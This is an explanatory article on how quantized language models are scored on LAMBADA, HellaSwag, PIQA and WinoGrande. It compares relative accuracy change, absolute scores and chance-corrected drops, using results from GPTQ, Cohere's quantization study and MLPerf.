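# Evaluating quantized language models with zero-shot benchmarks: relative accuracy change and absolute scores

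## Quantization and the four benchmarks

Quantization means storing a language model's numbers with fewer bits, and sometimes computing with fewer bits as well. Most of these numbers are weights, which are learned during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. A weight usually takes 16 bits after training, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 3.5 gigabytes, which is little enough for an ordinary laptop. But the numbers become less precise, so the model no longer computes exactly what it did before.

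To measure how much quantization degrades a model, researchers run the quantized model and the original on the same tests and compare their accuracy, the share of items each gets right. The original, usually in 16-bit numbers, serves as the full-precision baseline. The tests often include LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash et al., 2023), for example, included all four in its evaluation of 8-bit versions of models with up to 52 billion weights. These four tests were built between 2016 and 2019 to measure language understanding, and were only later used to measure the effects of quantization.

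### Rounding a row of weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so the method lays 16 evenly spaced grid points over a group of weights and moves each weight to the closest one. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LoopQ*, write the symmetric version as

Q(x) = c · clip(round(x / c), q_min, q_max)

where c is the scale, meaning the distance between grid points, and the clip keeps the integer within the range that the bits allow (−8 to 7 for four bits). A common choice for c is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign, divided by 7. Take a row of six weights whose largest is 0.70, which makes the scale 0.10:

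| Original weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Reconstructed value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| −0.17 | −1.7 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The file stores the six integers and one scale. Multiplying each integer by the scale gives the reconstructed value, which in this example differs from the original by at most half a step, 0.05.

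The symmetric grid leaves some of its points unused because no value in the row is below −0.31. *AWEQ* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2023) gives a more general formula that sets the step to (maximum − minimum) / (2^b − 1) for b bits and adds an integer offset, the zero-point, to align the grid with the data. For this row, the step would shrink from 0.10 to about 0.067.

A single large value does much more harm than a lopsided range. If the 0.70 is replaced with 2.80, the symmetric scale becomes 0.40. Then −0.17, 0.06 and 0.02 all round to zero, while 0.42 and −0.31 become 0.40 and −0.40. Practical formats limit this harm by giving each small block of weights its own scale. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes older formats that store a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 32 weights or so. These add one bit per weight, so a "4-bit" format actually uses 5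 bits per weight. Newer formats reduce this overhead by quantizing the scales as well.

### Which numbers, and when

A model multiplies its weights by activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. Weight-only quantization leaves the activations at 16 bits. The usual shorthand gives the number of bits for each, so W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

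Weight-only quantization saves memory and speeds up the model because the chip has less data to move. Ahmadian and colleagues explain that this speedup levels off in larger models, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. When both weights and activations are 8-bit integers, the chip can multiply the integers directly, which is faster. In Ahmadian and colleagues' scheme, each row of activations and each column of weights has its own scale. The chip multiplies the two integer matrices and then applies both sets of scales to the result.

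Activations are harder to round, because a few channels in them often carry values far larger than the rest, and these do to the grid what the 2.80 did above. Accuracies from Li and colleagues show how far apart the two cases can lie:

| Model and setting | PIQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 16-bit | 78.36% | 56.44% | 67.12% |
| LLaMA-7B, 4-bit weights, round-to-nearest | 77.90% | 55.83% | 65.62% |
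| LLaMA-7B, 3-bit weights, round-to-nearest | 75.77% | 53.02% | 63.32% |
| OPT-175B, 16-bit | 79.76% | 59.37% | 72.68% |
| OPT-175B, plain W8A8 | 53.43% | 25.61% | 50.32% |
| OPT-175B, W8A8 with SmoothQuant | 79.70% | 59.20% | 71.20% |

Rounding LLaMA-7B's weights to 4 bits lowers its accuracy by about a point. Plain W8A8, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, reduces OPT-175B to roughly chance accuracy. SmoothQuant, a method that divides each activation channel by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. The two models differ 25-fold in size, so this is not a controlled comparison of quantizing weights and quantizing activations. Size alone doesn't seem to cause the activation outliers, however. Ahmadian and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch under different settings and found that stronger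 weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) cut the average accuracy lost to 8-bit quantization from 1.36% to 0.09%. With their best recipe, a 52-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of a percent over eight tasks.

All the methods in the table are forms of post-training quantization, which converts a finished model. Some need calibration data, a sample of text to run through the model while choosing scales or correcting rounding errors. Round-to-nearest on weights needs none. The alternative is quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so the weights can adapt to it. This is usually too expensive for a large model, and nearly all the studies that report accuracy changes on the four benchmarks convert finished models.

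### What the four tests ask

| Benchmark | Task | Options | Chance level | Items usually scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | None | Close to 0% | 5,153 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the right continuation | 4 | 25% | About 10,000 |
| PIQA | Pick the workable solution | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
| WinoGrande | Fill the blank with one of two names or nouns | 2 | 50% | 1,267 |

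The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give, and it limits how far a score can meaningfully fall.

LAMBADA takes its passages from unpublished novels. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, wanted texts whose last word people can guess after reading the whole passage but not after reading only the final sentence, so that a model which tracks just the last few words would fail. They filtered hard. First they threw out every passage in which any of four simple language models gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Then one person had to guess the word from the full passage, a second person had to guess it too, and ten others, with three tries each, had to fail on the final sentence alone. About one passage in 25 survived. An invented item in this style:

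> The ferry had stopped running in March, and of everyone left on the island only Ilse could still row. Her brother offered to mend the engine. "With what?" she said. "You sold the tools." He looked at the water for a while, then asked if she would at least teach him to ___

The last sentence alone suggests "swim", but the full passage shows that the missing word is "row". As in this example, the missing word appears earlier in over 80% of the real passages, and nearly half of the missing words are proper nouns. All the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 had an accuracy below 1%.

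HellaSwag came out of a disappointment. Its predecessor, SWAG, asked models to pick the most likely next event out of four, and the language model BERT soon scored over 86% on it, close to the human 88%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, then deleted the context and showed BERT only the endings. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to just 74.8%, so BERT was mostly picking up stylistic traces of the machine-written wrong answers. For the new test they took contexts from video captions (the ActivityNet collection) and from how-to articles on the website WikiHow, and had a better language model, the original GPT, write the wrong endings. A classifier then tried to tell real endings from generated ones. Fresh generations replaced whichever fakes it caught easily, and the loop ran again. Finally people weeded out fakes that were in fact plausible. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), a later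 paper on the test's validity, sums up the aim as wrong answers that look plausible to a language model and nonsensical to humans. Humans scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. An invented item:

> How to clean a cast-iron pan. Let the pan cool until you can touch it. Rinse it with warm water and scrub off the bits of food.
>
> A. Dry it at once with a towel and rub a thin film of oil over the surface.
> B. Put the pan in a drawer while it is wet.
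> C. Scrub the towel until the water is warm and rinse the food again.
> D. Heat the oil in the sink and let the food dry on it overnight.

The lengths of the endings matter for scoring. In the real data, generated WikiHow endings average 41 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and ActivityNet endings average 13.

PIQA is about everyday physics. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, reasoned that people seldom write down what everyone knows about objects, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, so a model that learns from text might never pick it up. They showed annotators pages from instructables.com, a site of do-it-yourself instructions, and asked for a goal, a working solution and a subtle variant of that solution that fails. About 60% of the pairs differ by an edit of one or two words. For instance:

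> Goal: Keep a cutting board from sliding on the counter.
> 1. Lay a damp cloth under the board.
> 2. Lay a damp cloth over the board.

Humans got 94.9%. The best model in the paper, RoBERTa, got 77.1% on the test items after training on PIQA's 16,000 training pairs.

WinoGrande scales up an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose 273 expert-written problems ask what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 models were solving around 90% of them, and Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that word associations were doing much of the work. They paid crowd workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or so swaps the answer. Each pair had to contain a word from a random WikiHow article, which kept the topics varied. An invented pair:

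> Nadia handed her coat to Petra while they waited at the bus stop, because _ was far too cold. (Petra)
> Nadia handed her coat to Petra while they waited at the bus stop, because _ was far too warm. (Nadia)

Three other workers checked each of the 77,000 collected questions, and 53,000 passed. An algorithm called AFLite, also used to filter PIQA, then removed questions that gave away their answers. It trains 64 simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the sentences, drops the questions that they most reliably get right, and repeats. That left 12,282 questions, about a third of them without their twin. Humans score 94%. The answers to the 1,767 test questions are not public, so researchers report results on the 1,267 development questions instead, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains.

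In the original HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande experiments, models were first trained on thousands of items from the same benchmark. Quantization studies skip this training and test models zero-shot, which means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. The test items may still have appeared in a model's training data. The HellaSwag paper also uses "zero-shot" differently, for test items about activities that are absent from its training set.

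### Scoring without a generated answer

In none of the four tests, as quantization studies usually run them, does the model write out an answer. The score comes from probabilities. Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and a single pass over a text yields these probabilities at every position. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, spell out the procedure for multiple choice:

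1. Append the first option to the question and run the model once over the whole text.
2. At each token of the option, read off the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token.
3. Add these logarithms up. The sum is the log-probability of the option given the question.
4. Do the same for the other options. The option with the highest sum is the model's answer.

In symbols, for a question x and an option y with tokens y₀ to yₘ₋₁:

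log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model assigns the words of the first cutting-board solution the log-probabilities −4.0 (Lay), −0.9 (a), −1.6 (damp), −0.7 (cloth), −1.1 (under), −0.3 (the) and −0.4 (board), which add up to −9.0. The second solution has the same first four values, then −1.5 (over), −0.3 and −0.6, for a total of −9.6. The first solution therefore scores higher by 0.6. Because the first four words contribute equally to both sums, only the last three affect the comparison, and quantization changes the outcome only if it moves the difference between the sums by more than 0.6.

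The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. This is rarely a problem for quantization research, since quantizing a model already requires having its weights.

Longer options have a handicap under this rule. A logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each extra token can only lower the sum. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the option's length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a short technical note, lists the variants. The plain sum gives the metric called acc, and dividing by the number of bytes (for plain English text, the number of characters) gives acc_norm. Here are possible sums for the cast-iron pan:

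| Ending | Length in bytes | Sum of log-probabilities | Sum per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 72 | −29.0 | −0.403 |
| B | 40 | −17.0 | −0.425 |
| C | 65 | −34.0 | −0.523 |
| D | 62 | −31.0 | −0.500 |

The same model output counts as incorrect under acc, where B, the short and wrong ending, scores highest, but as correct under acc_norm, where A scores highest.

Suppose quantization lowers A's sum to −31.0 and leaves the other sums unchanged. A's score per byte drops to −0.431, just behind B's, so the item turns from right to wrong under acc_norm. The item was already wrong under acc, so that result doesn't change. Two papers can therefore quantize the same model in the same way, run the same benchmark, and report different changes in accuracy if one uses acc and the other acc_norm.

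Some groups, including Qamar and colleagues, divide by the number of tokens instead. EleutherAI objects that two models with different tokenizers would then get different scores even if they gave every string the same probability. This objection hardly applies to comparisons between a model and its quantized version, since both use the same tokens. However, dividing by tokens and dividing by bytes can still produce different winners.

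Whether length normalization helps depends on the benchmark. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, finds that it frequently over-corrects and favours long answers, and proposes a rule with an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. Normalization makes little difference when the options have similar lengths. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark suite, found no significant difference between acc and acc_norm on such prompts. PIQA should be close to this case because its paired solutions differ so little. HellaSwag's options vary more in length, so a HellaSwag score is hard to use without the name of the metric.

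The usual implementation of WinoGrande avoids the length problem by putting each candidate into the blank and scoring only the words after it. In the coat example, the context ends with "because Petra" in one case and "because Nadia" in the other, and the score in each case is the log-probability of "was far too cold". If that is −6.1 after Petra and −6.9 after Nadia, the model's answer is Petra. Both scores are sums over the same words, so they need no length correction, and a common name has no advantage over a rare one.

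LAMBADA tests whether the model, always choosing its most probable next token, would produce the exact missing word. There are no options to rank, and a near-synonym counts as wrong. The test also needs only one pass, with the correct word already in place. The model is correct if each of the word's tokens has the highest probability in the entire vocabulary at its position.

LAMBADA also exists in more than one version. Many studies use a copy of the test passages that OpenAI processed for its own experiments. EleutherAI distributes this copy as *lambada openai*, together with machine translations into German, Spanish, French and Italian. The copy differs from the original release, so accuracies on the two are not comparable. Careful researchers name the version they use; Fang and colleagues, for instance, specify OpenAI's LAMBADA, and acc_norm for the other tasks wherever it exists.

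### The evaluation harness

The Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), software from the research group EleutherAI, implements most of these conventions. It defines the data source, prompt format and scoring rule for each benchmark, and runs any model through it. The documentation for version 0.4.12 lists over 60 academic benchmarks and direct support for loading quantized models. By default, lm-eval reports a standard error with each accuracy. It can also save the result for every item, so users can later see which answers changed.

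A common tool matters because the benchmarks' creators left no standard way to run them on today's models. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, name LAMBADA and HellaSwag among the benchmarks that others had to retrofit. Small choices in the retrofitting can change scores substantially. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they measured Mistral-7B at 50.1% when the prompt gave only the question and at 72.4% with an exam-style prompt. GPT-NeoX-20B instead dropped from 38.0% to 26.6% with the exam-style prompt. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that different implementations of the exam benchmark MMLU gave widely different scores and even changed how the models ranked.

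LLaMA-7B's half-point loss on PIQA at 4 bits is tiny next to swings of 10 or 20 points. A baseline copied from another paper may come from a different prompt, scoring rule or version of LAMBADA, and can easily be off by more than the effect of quantization. The safe baseline is the original model, rerun with the same harness version and task settings as the quantized model.

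## The case for reporting change from the full-precision baseline

People quantize a model to keep what it can already do while using less memory or time. On this view, a benchmark should measure how much of the original model's ability remains, and the original is the natural control because it has the same architecture and training history. If both versions also get the same prompts and scoring rule, only the precision differs, so any change in score comes from the rounding.

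An absolute score reflects both the damage from quantization and the quality of the original model. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) rounded the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B to 4 bits and tested both on LAMBADA. OPT fell from 75.59% in 16 bits to 71.34%, a loss of more than four points, while BLOOM fell from 67.40% to 66.70%, a loss of less than one. BLOOM therefore lost less accuracy, even though OPT still scored higher after rounding. The eight-point gap between the originals has nothing to do with rounding. Ahmadian and colleagues note that the two models differ in architecture, training data, infrastructure and training settings. The same reasoning suggests that benchmark items in the training data would raise the scores of a model's original and quantized versions similarly, though that claim needs separate support.

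Using a baseline from another paper can make a loss look like a gain. For OPT-175B in 16 bits, Frantar and colleagues measured 81.07% on PIQA, while the AWEQ paper gives 79.76%. Frantar and colleagues' 4-bit version scored 81.00%, which is 0.07 points below their own baseline but 1.24 points above the AWEQ figure.

### How the four tests became customary

GPTQ, the method that Frantar and colleagues introduced, treats the original as its target as well as its yardstick. It works through the model layer by layer and looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

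‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W holds the layer's original weights and X the layer's inputs on calibration text (128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages). After rounding one column of weights, GPTQ adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded, so that they cancel as much of the new error as possible. Here are some of the resulting LAMBADA accuracies, in percent, with plain round-to-nearest (RTN) for comparison:

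| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit RTN | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit RTN | 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 39.16 | 18.34 | 34.74 | 0.10 | 13.93 |
| OPT-30B | 72.39 | 70.48 | 72.40 | 1.46 | 69.69 |
| OPT-66B | 74.93 | 13.08 | 74.50 | 2.00 | 57.02 |
| OPT-175B | 75.59 | 71.34 | 76.80 | 0.00 | 76.19 |

Without the 16-bit column, OPT-66B's 13.08% would look like the score of a very weak model. It is lower than the score of a rounded OPT-125M, which has about one five-hundredth as many weights. The baseline shows that OPT-66B was a good model before rounding removed most of its accuracy, while OPT-30B lost only two points. GPTQ's 74.50% shows that the rounding method caused the loss, since GPTQ kept nearly all of the accuracy at 4 bits. Frantar and colleagues found many dead units in the early layers of OPT-66B and suspect that these make it harder to compress.

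OPT-66B's accuracy also fell on PIQA, from 79.76% to 60.07%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts running text, rose from 9.34 to 110 on Wikipedia articles. But LAMBADA shows severe damage most clearly. At 3 bits, plain rounding left the four models in the table between 0% and 2% on LAMBADA and close to chance on PIQA, at 51% to 56%.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, averaged accuracy over LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, with weights at 3 to 8 bits. They chose these four tasks mainly because earlier quantization papers had used them, which made the results comparable. Nobody had shown that these tasks were the best at detecting damage from quantization. They came to prefer perplexity, which gives less noisy results because it varies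 continuously, and which had a correlation of −0.94 with zero-shot accuracy in their experiments. They kept accuracy in the main text because perplexity is hard to interpret.

LAMBADA also serves as a quick first check. In *FPTQ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a method for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on it first. Accuracy went from 73.74% to 73.80% for LLaMA-7B, from 76.19% to 75.74% for LLaMA-13B, and from 79.20% to 79.14% for LLaMA-65B. They call the test valuable for checking precision quickly, but concede that it may not reflect a model's overall capabilities. LLaMA-13B, for example, lost less than half a point on LAMBADA but 3.6 points on the exam benchmark MMLU.

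### The Cohere training runs

Rounding hurts OPT much more than BLOOM. Several groups had attributed this kind of damage to model size, because large activation outliers seemed to appear on their own once models passed about 6 billion parameters, but BLOOM didn't fit that explanation. Ahmadian and colleagues suspected the training settings instead, so they kept the architecture fixed and varied only those settings.

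Their first models, with 410 million parameters, lost very little under quantization, so they moved the comparison to models with 6 billion. Each 6B run took 75,000 steps, about three days on 128 processor cores. They then converted every model to W8A8 and tested both versions on eight tasks: the usual four, two portions of the cause-and-effect test COPA, the story-ending test StoryCloze, and the question-answering set Paralex. For each task, they divided the change in score by the score before quantization, then averaged these percentages.

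Besides weight decay, they varied gradient clipping, dropout and the 16-bit number format used in training. Gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient used in each training update. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. The bf16 format uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, while fp16 uses only 5, so bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes.

| Setting under test | Other settings | Average relative change after W8A8 |
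|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | No gradient clipping | −0.09% |
| Weight decay 0.001 | No gradient clipping | −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | Weight decay 0.001 | +0.41% |
| No dropout | Weight decay 0.1, clipping | +0.32% |
| Dropout 0.8 | Weight decay 0.1, clipping | −0.57% |
| Training in bf16 | Weight decay 0.01, clipping | +0.77% |
| Training in fp16 | Weight decay 0.01, clipping | −1.73% |

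Clipping seems to make up for weak weight decay, and fp16 training does the most harm. But the differences are small, and each setting was trained only once. One of the COPA portions has just 100 questions, so a single changed answer moves the eight-task average by nearly 0.2%. Much of the two largest losses also comes from LAMBADA. In the fp16 model, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 57.31% to 53.02%, which accounts for more than half of the average loss.

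Measurements inside the networks make the finding more credible. Ahmadian and colleagues compared the activations entering one attention layer before and after rounding, and found an error 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model. The large models also fit the finding, since BLOOM-176B was trained in bf16 and OPT-175B in fp16. Except for the model with dropout at 0.8, which averaged 51%, the 6B variants had similar average scores before quantization, roughly 64% to 66%, so their relative losses had nearly the same starting point.

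Ahmadian and colleagues then combined the favourable settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout, bf16) and fully trained models with 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Under W8A8, the eight-task average fell by half a point at 410M and 6B and by a quarter of a point at 13B, and it barely changed at 52B. On LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA, the 52B model lost 0.01%. For OPT-66B, the OPT model closest in size, they cite a drop of about 42%, reported earlier by Dettmers and others.

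The Cohere models and OPT differ in size and training text, and another group ran the OPT tests, so the quantized models' raw scores alone can't be used to compare how much accuracy each lost to quantization. A quantized Cohere model might score higher than a quantized OPT model because it was already better before quantization. Measuring each model's loss against its own full-precision score rules out that explanation.

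Reporting change from the full-precision baseline doesn't remove differences between quantization methods, though. Ahmadian and colleagues also cite a 29.5% loss on LAMBADA for BLOOM-176B under a simple 4-bit scheme. Frantar and colleagues' 4-bit rounding, which fits a separate grid to each row of weights, lowered the same model's score by 0.7 points. A relative loss depends on both the model and the rounding scheme, so neither number alone measures BLOOM's sensitivity to 4-bit quantization.

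### Relative accuracy in 2026 papers and in MLPerf

Papers from 2026 still report results relative to the full-precision baseline. Fang and colleagues quantize both the weights and activations of Ouro 1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, to 4 bits and report that it keeps 92.23% of its 16-bit accuracy. The figure is a mean over five tasks, including LAMBADA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) also compares each quantized model with its 16-bit original.

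Babaoglu and colleagues use a second baseline besides the 16-bit original. Their method stores a model once and can run it at 3, 4 or 5 bits, so they also quantize the model separately for each width. The gap to the 16-bit original shows the total accuracy lost to quantization, and the gap to the separately quantized model shows the extra loss from sharing one file. The right baseline depends on the decision being made. Someone who has already settled on 4 bits may care only about the second gap.

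This also means that a percentage can't be interpreted without its reference point. Fang and colleagues' figure of a 67.8% average relative improvement in accuracy compares their method with the best competing quantization method, so it isn't a recovery rate. It can be that large because the competitors do so badly at W4A4. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) gives recovery rates relative to the original model, then compares methods by the difference between their rates. In the 4-bit format MXFP4, QuaRot and SpinQuant, two methods that rotate the weights and activations to spread out outliers, had recovery rates 6.20% and 7.73% worse than plain rounding.

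Hardware makers must meet a relative accuracy standard to compete in MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons that compares how fast different systems run the same models. If only speed counted, entrants could gain an advantage by quantizing a model so heavily that its output became useless. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the founding paper, set accuracy targets to prevent this. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require entries in the closed division, which is for like-for-like comparisons, to reach 99% or 99.9% of the reference accuracy, depending on the task. Submitters may change the model's weights only by quantizing them. According to Dell Technologies, a regular entrant, they may calibrate the quantization but may not retrain the model. The reference model therefore remains the control, much as in a research paper, although most MLPerf references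 use 32-bit numbers and research papers usually use 16-bit baselines.

MLPerf's thresholds are strict by the standards of the research literature. In the LAMBADA results above, OPT-30B after 4-bit rounding has a recovery of 97.4% and would fail both thresholds, even though its two-point loss looks mild next to OPT-66B's collapse. OPT-66B after GPTQ, at 99.4%, would pass the lower threshold and fail the higher one. In an early round of the competition, NVIDIA's 8-bit versions of a recommendation model and a medical imaging model kept more than 99.9% of the 32-bit accuracy, but the language model BERT needed 16-bit numbers to meet the higher threshold.

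### Decisions that need absolute scores

A buyer with 4 gigabytes of memory doesn't want to know which model lost least. Fang and colleagues list memory use and five-task mean accuracy for two sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Model | Memory | Mean accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit | 2.99 GiB | 54.10% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 3.38 GiB | 60.00% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 16-bit | 6.98 GiB | 63.18% | 100% |

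The larger model loses 5% of its accuracy when quantized to 4 bits, but it still scores six points higher than the unquantized smaller model and uses slightly more memory. Ranking the two by recovery alone would favour the smaller model, whose recovery is 100% only because it was not quantized.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer designed their study around this kind of choice. They plotted absolute accuracy against the total number of bits in the model, so a 30B model at 8 bits is compared with a 60B model at 4 bits. For a given total, accuracy improved steadily as precision dropped from 16 bits to 4, because lower precision left room for more parameters. The trend reversed at 3 bits, where the largest OPT and Pythia models fell to around 35% on the four-task mean, not far above the 31% expected from guessing.

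A larger model quantized to fewer bits doesn't always outperform a smaller model at more bits. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs*, found that LLaMA-2-70B averaged 38.46% after 2-bit quantization with a method called OmniQuant, against 51.11% for LLaMA-2-7B at 4 bits, even though the 2-bit model needs about five times the memory. With GPTQ, however, LLaMA-2-13B at 3 bits outscored the 7B model at 4 bits, 55.44% to 52.86%.

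When two models have similar scores, the choice of tasks can determine which one scores higher. In the Cohere study, the 52B model with 4-bit weights and the 13B model with 16-bit weights both need about 26 gigabytes. The 52B model has the higher eight-task average, 73.72% to 72.83%, but the 13B model leads by 72.0% to 71.4% when the average includes only LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande.

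Even when relative change is the right quantity to measure, it can mislead if the baseline is weak. Cohere's 410M model scored 50.8% on WinoGrande before quantization and 51.5% after W8A8. Guessing gives 50%, so the model had almost no above-chance accuracy to lose, and the result is not evidence that it is robust. An average can hide the same problem. Fang and colleagues report that LoopFormer, a small model, keeps 97.0% of its mean accuracy at W4A4, which looks better than Ouro 1.4B's 92.23%. But LoopFormer's 16-bit score on WinoGrande is only 51.07%. On LAMBADA, where guessing scores close to zero, LoopFormer keeps 91.8% of its accuracy and Ouro 94.6%. Reporting the baseline score along with the change, as Ahmadian and colleagues do in their per-task tables, would expose most such cases.

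Some quantized models have no higher-precision original to compare with. AMD's entry in round 6.0 of MLPerf Inference included Llama 2 70B, running in a 4-bit format, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Llama 2 70B has a public 16-bit version that can serve as a control, but OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already in 4 bits. Converting these weights to 16 bits stores the same values in a larger file, without recovering what rounding removed. Anyone who compresses gpt-oss further can use the released model as the baseline, but the comparison will leave out any accuracy lost in the first step to 4 bits.

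## How the change is calculated and what each formula hides

Even with a sound baseline, the same two scores can give very different percentage changes, depending on the formula. Let A be the baseline accuracy, Q the quantized accuracy and C the chance level, all in percent.

| Measure | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A − Q | Percentage points |
| Relative drop | 100 × (A − Q) / A | Percent |
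| Recovery | 100 × Q / A | Percent |
| Chance-corrected drop | 100 × (A − Q) / (A − C) | Percent |

Recovery is 100% minus the relative drop, so the two give the same information. The chance-corrected drop, which fewer papers report, divides the loss by the difference between the baseline score and the score expected from guessing. On LAMBADA, where guessing scores practically zero, it is practically the same as the relative drop.

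Ahmadian and colleagues rounded the weights of their 52B model to 4 bits, and the formulas disagree about which benchmark suffered most:

| Benchmark | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Recovery | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 83.19% | 80.20% | 2.99 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 9.0% |
| HellaSwag | 82.48% | 72.22% | 10.26 | 12.4% | 87.6% | 17.9% |
| WinoGrande | 70.01% | 66.30% | 3.71 | 5.3% | 94.7% | 18.5% |
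| LAMBADA | 75.47% | 66.85% | 8.62 | 11.4% | 88.6% | 11.4% |

WinoGrande has the third-largest relative drop, far behind HellaSwag and LAMBADA, but the largest drop after correcting for chance. The 16-bit model gets 70% of the WinoGrande items right and random guessing would get 50%, so only 20 points of its score are above chance. Quantization removed 3.7 of those 20 points, but the relative drop divides 3.7 by the full 70. Even if quantization had reduced the model to pure guessing, its relative drop would have been 29% on WinoGrande, compared with 40% on PIQA, 70% on HellaSwag and 100% on LAMBADA. A relative drop of 10% is therefore about a third of the way to guessing on WinoGrande and a tenth of the way on LAMBADA.

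The chance-corrected drop has a simple interpretation. Suppose quantization replaced a share e of the model's answers with random guesses and left the others alone. The expected accuracy would be

Q = (1 − e) × A + e × C

and solving for e gives (A − Q) / (A − C), which is the chance-corrected drop. On WinoGrande, e is 18.5%, or about 235 of the 1,267 answers. Around 165 of those would have been right before, and coin flips would get about 117 of them right, for a net loss of 47 or so. Real rounding errors don't strike answers at random, so e is only an equivalent amount of damage. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, use independent random errors in a similar way, as a yardstick for how often a quantized model should change its answers.

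Chance correction also magnifies noise, because it divides by a smaller number. One WinoGrande item changes accuracy by 0.08 points but the chance-corrected drop by 0.4 points. If the 4-bit model had got two more WinoGrande items right, HellaSwag would have had the largest corrected drop, so the order of those two benchmarks means little. But WinoGrande's loss is clearly closer to HellaSwag's than it appears from the relative drop.

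### When the quantized model is guessing

The relative drop is most misleading when quantization has destroyed the model. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroQuant*, took a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters and applied a standard post-training method, with 8 bits for the attention weights and 4 bits for the feed-forward weights. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15.3 to about 135,000, which means that the model could no longer predict text at all. Its benchmark scores were:

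| Benchmark | Original | Quantized | Recovery | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 61.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| HellaSwag | 51.4% | 26.1% | 51% | 96% |
| PIQA | 71.4% | 50.4% | 71% | 98% |
| WinoGrande | 57.1% | 50.1% | 88% | 99% |

The chance-corrected column shows that the quantized model keeps almost none of the original's above-chance accuracy on any of the four tests, even though 88% recovery on WinoGrande makes it look usable.

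When quantization leaves two models at or near chance, the relative drop can also make the one that was originally more accurate look more damaged. Khan and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B to 3 bits and tested them on four benchmarks with four options per question, where guessing scores about 25%. Accuracy fell from 49.4% to 25.4% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 26.6% for the larger one. The relative drops are 49% and 61%, but the chance-corrected drops are nearly equal, at 98% and 96%.

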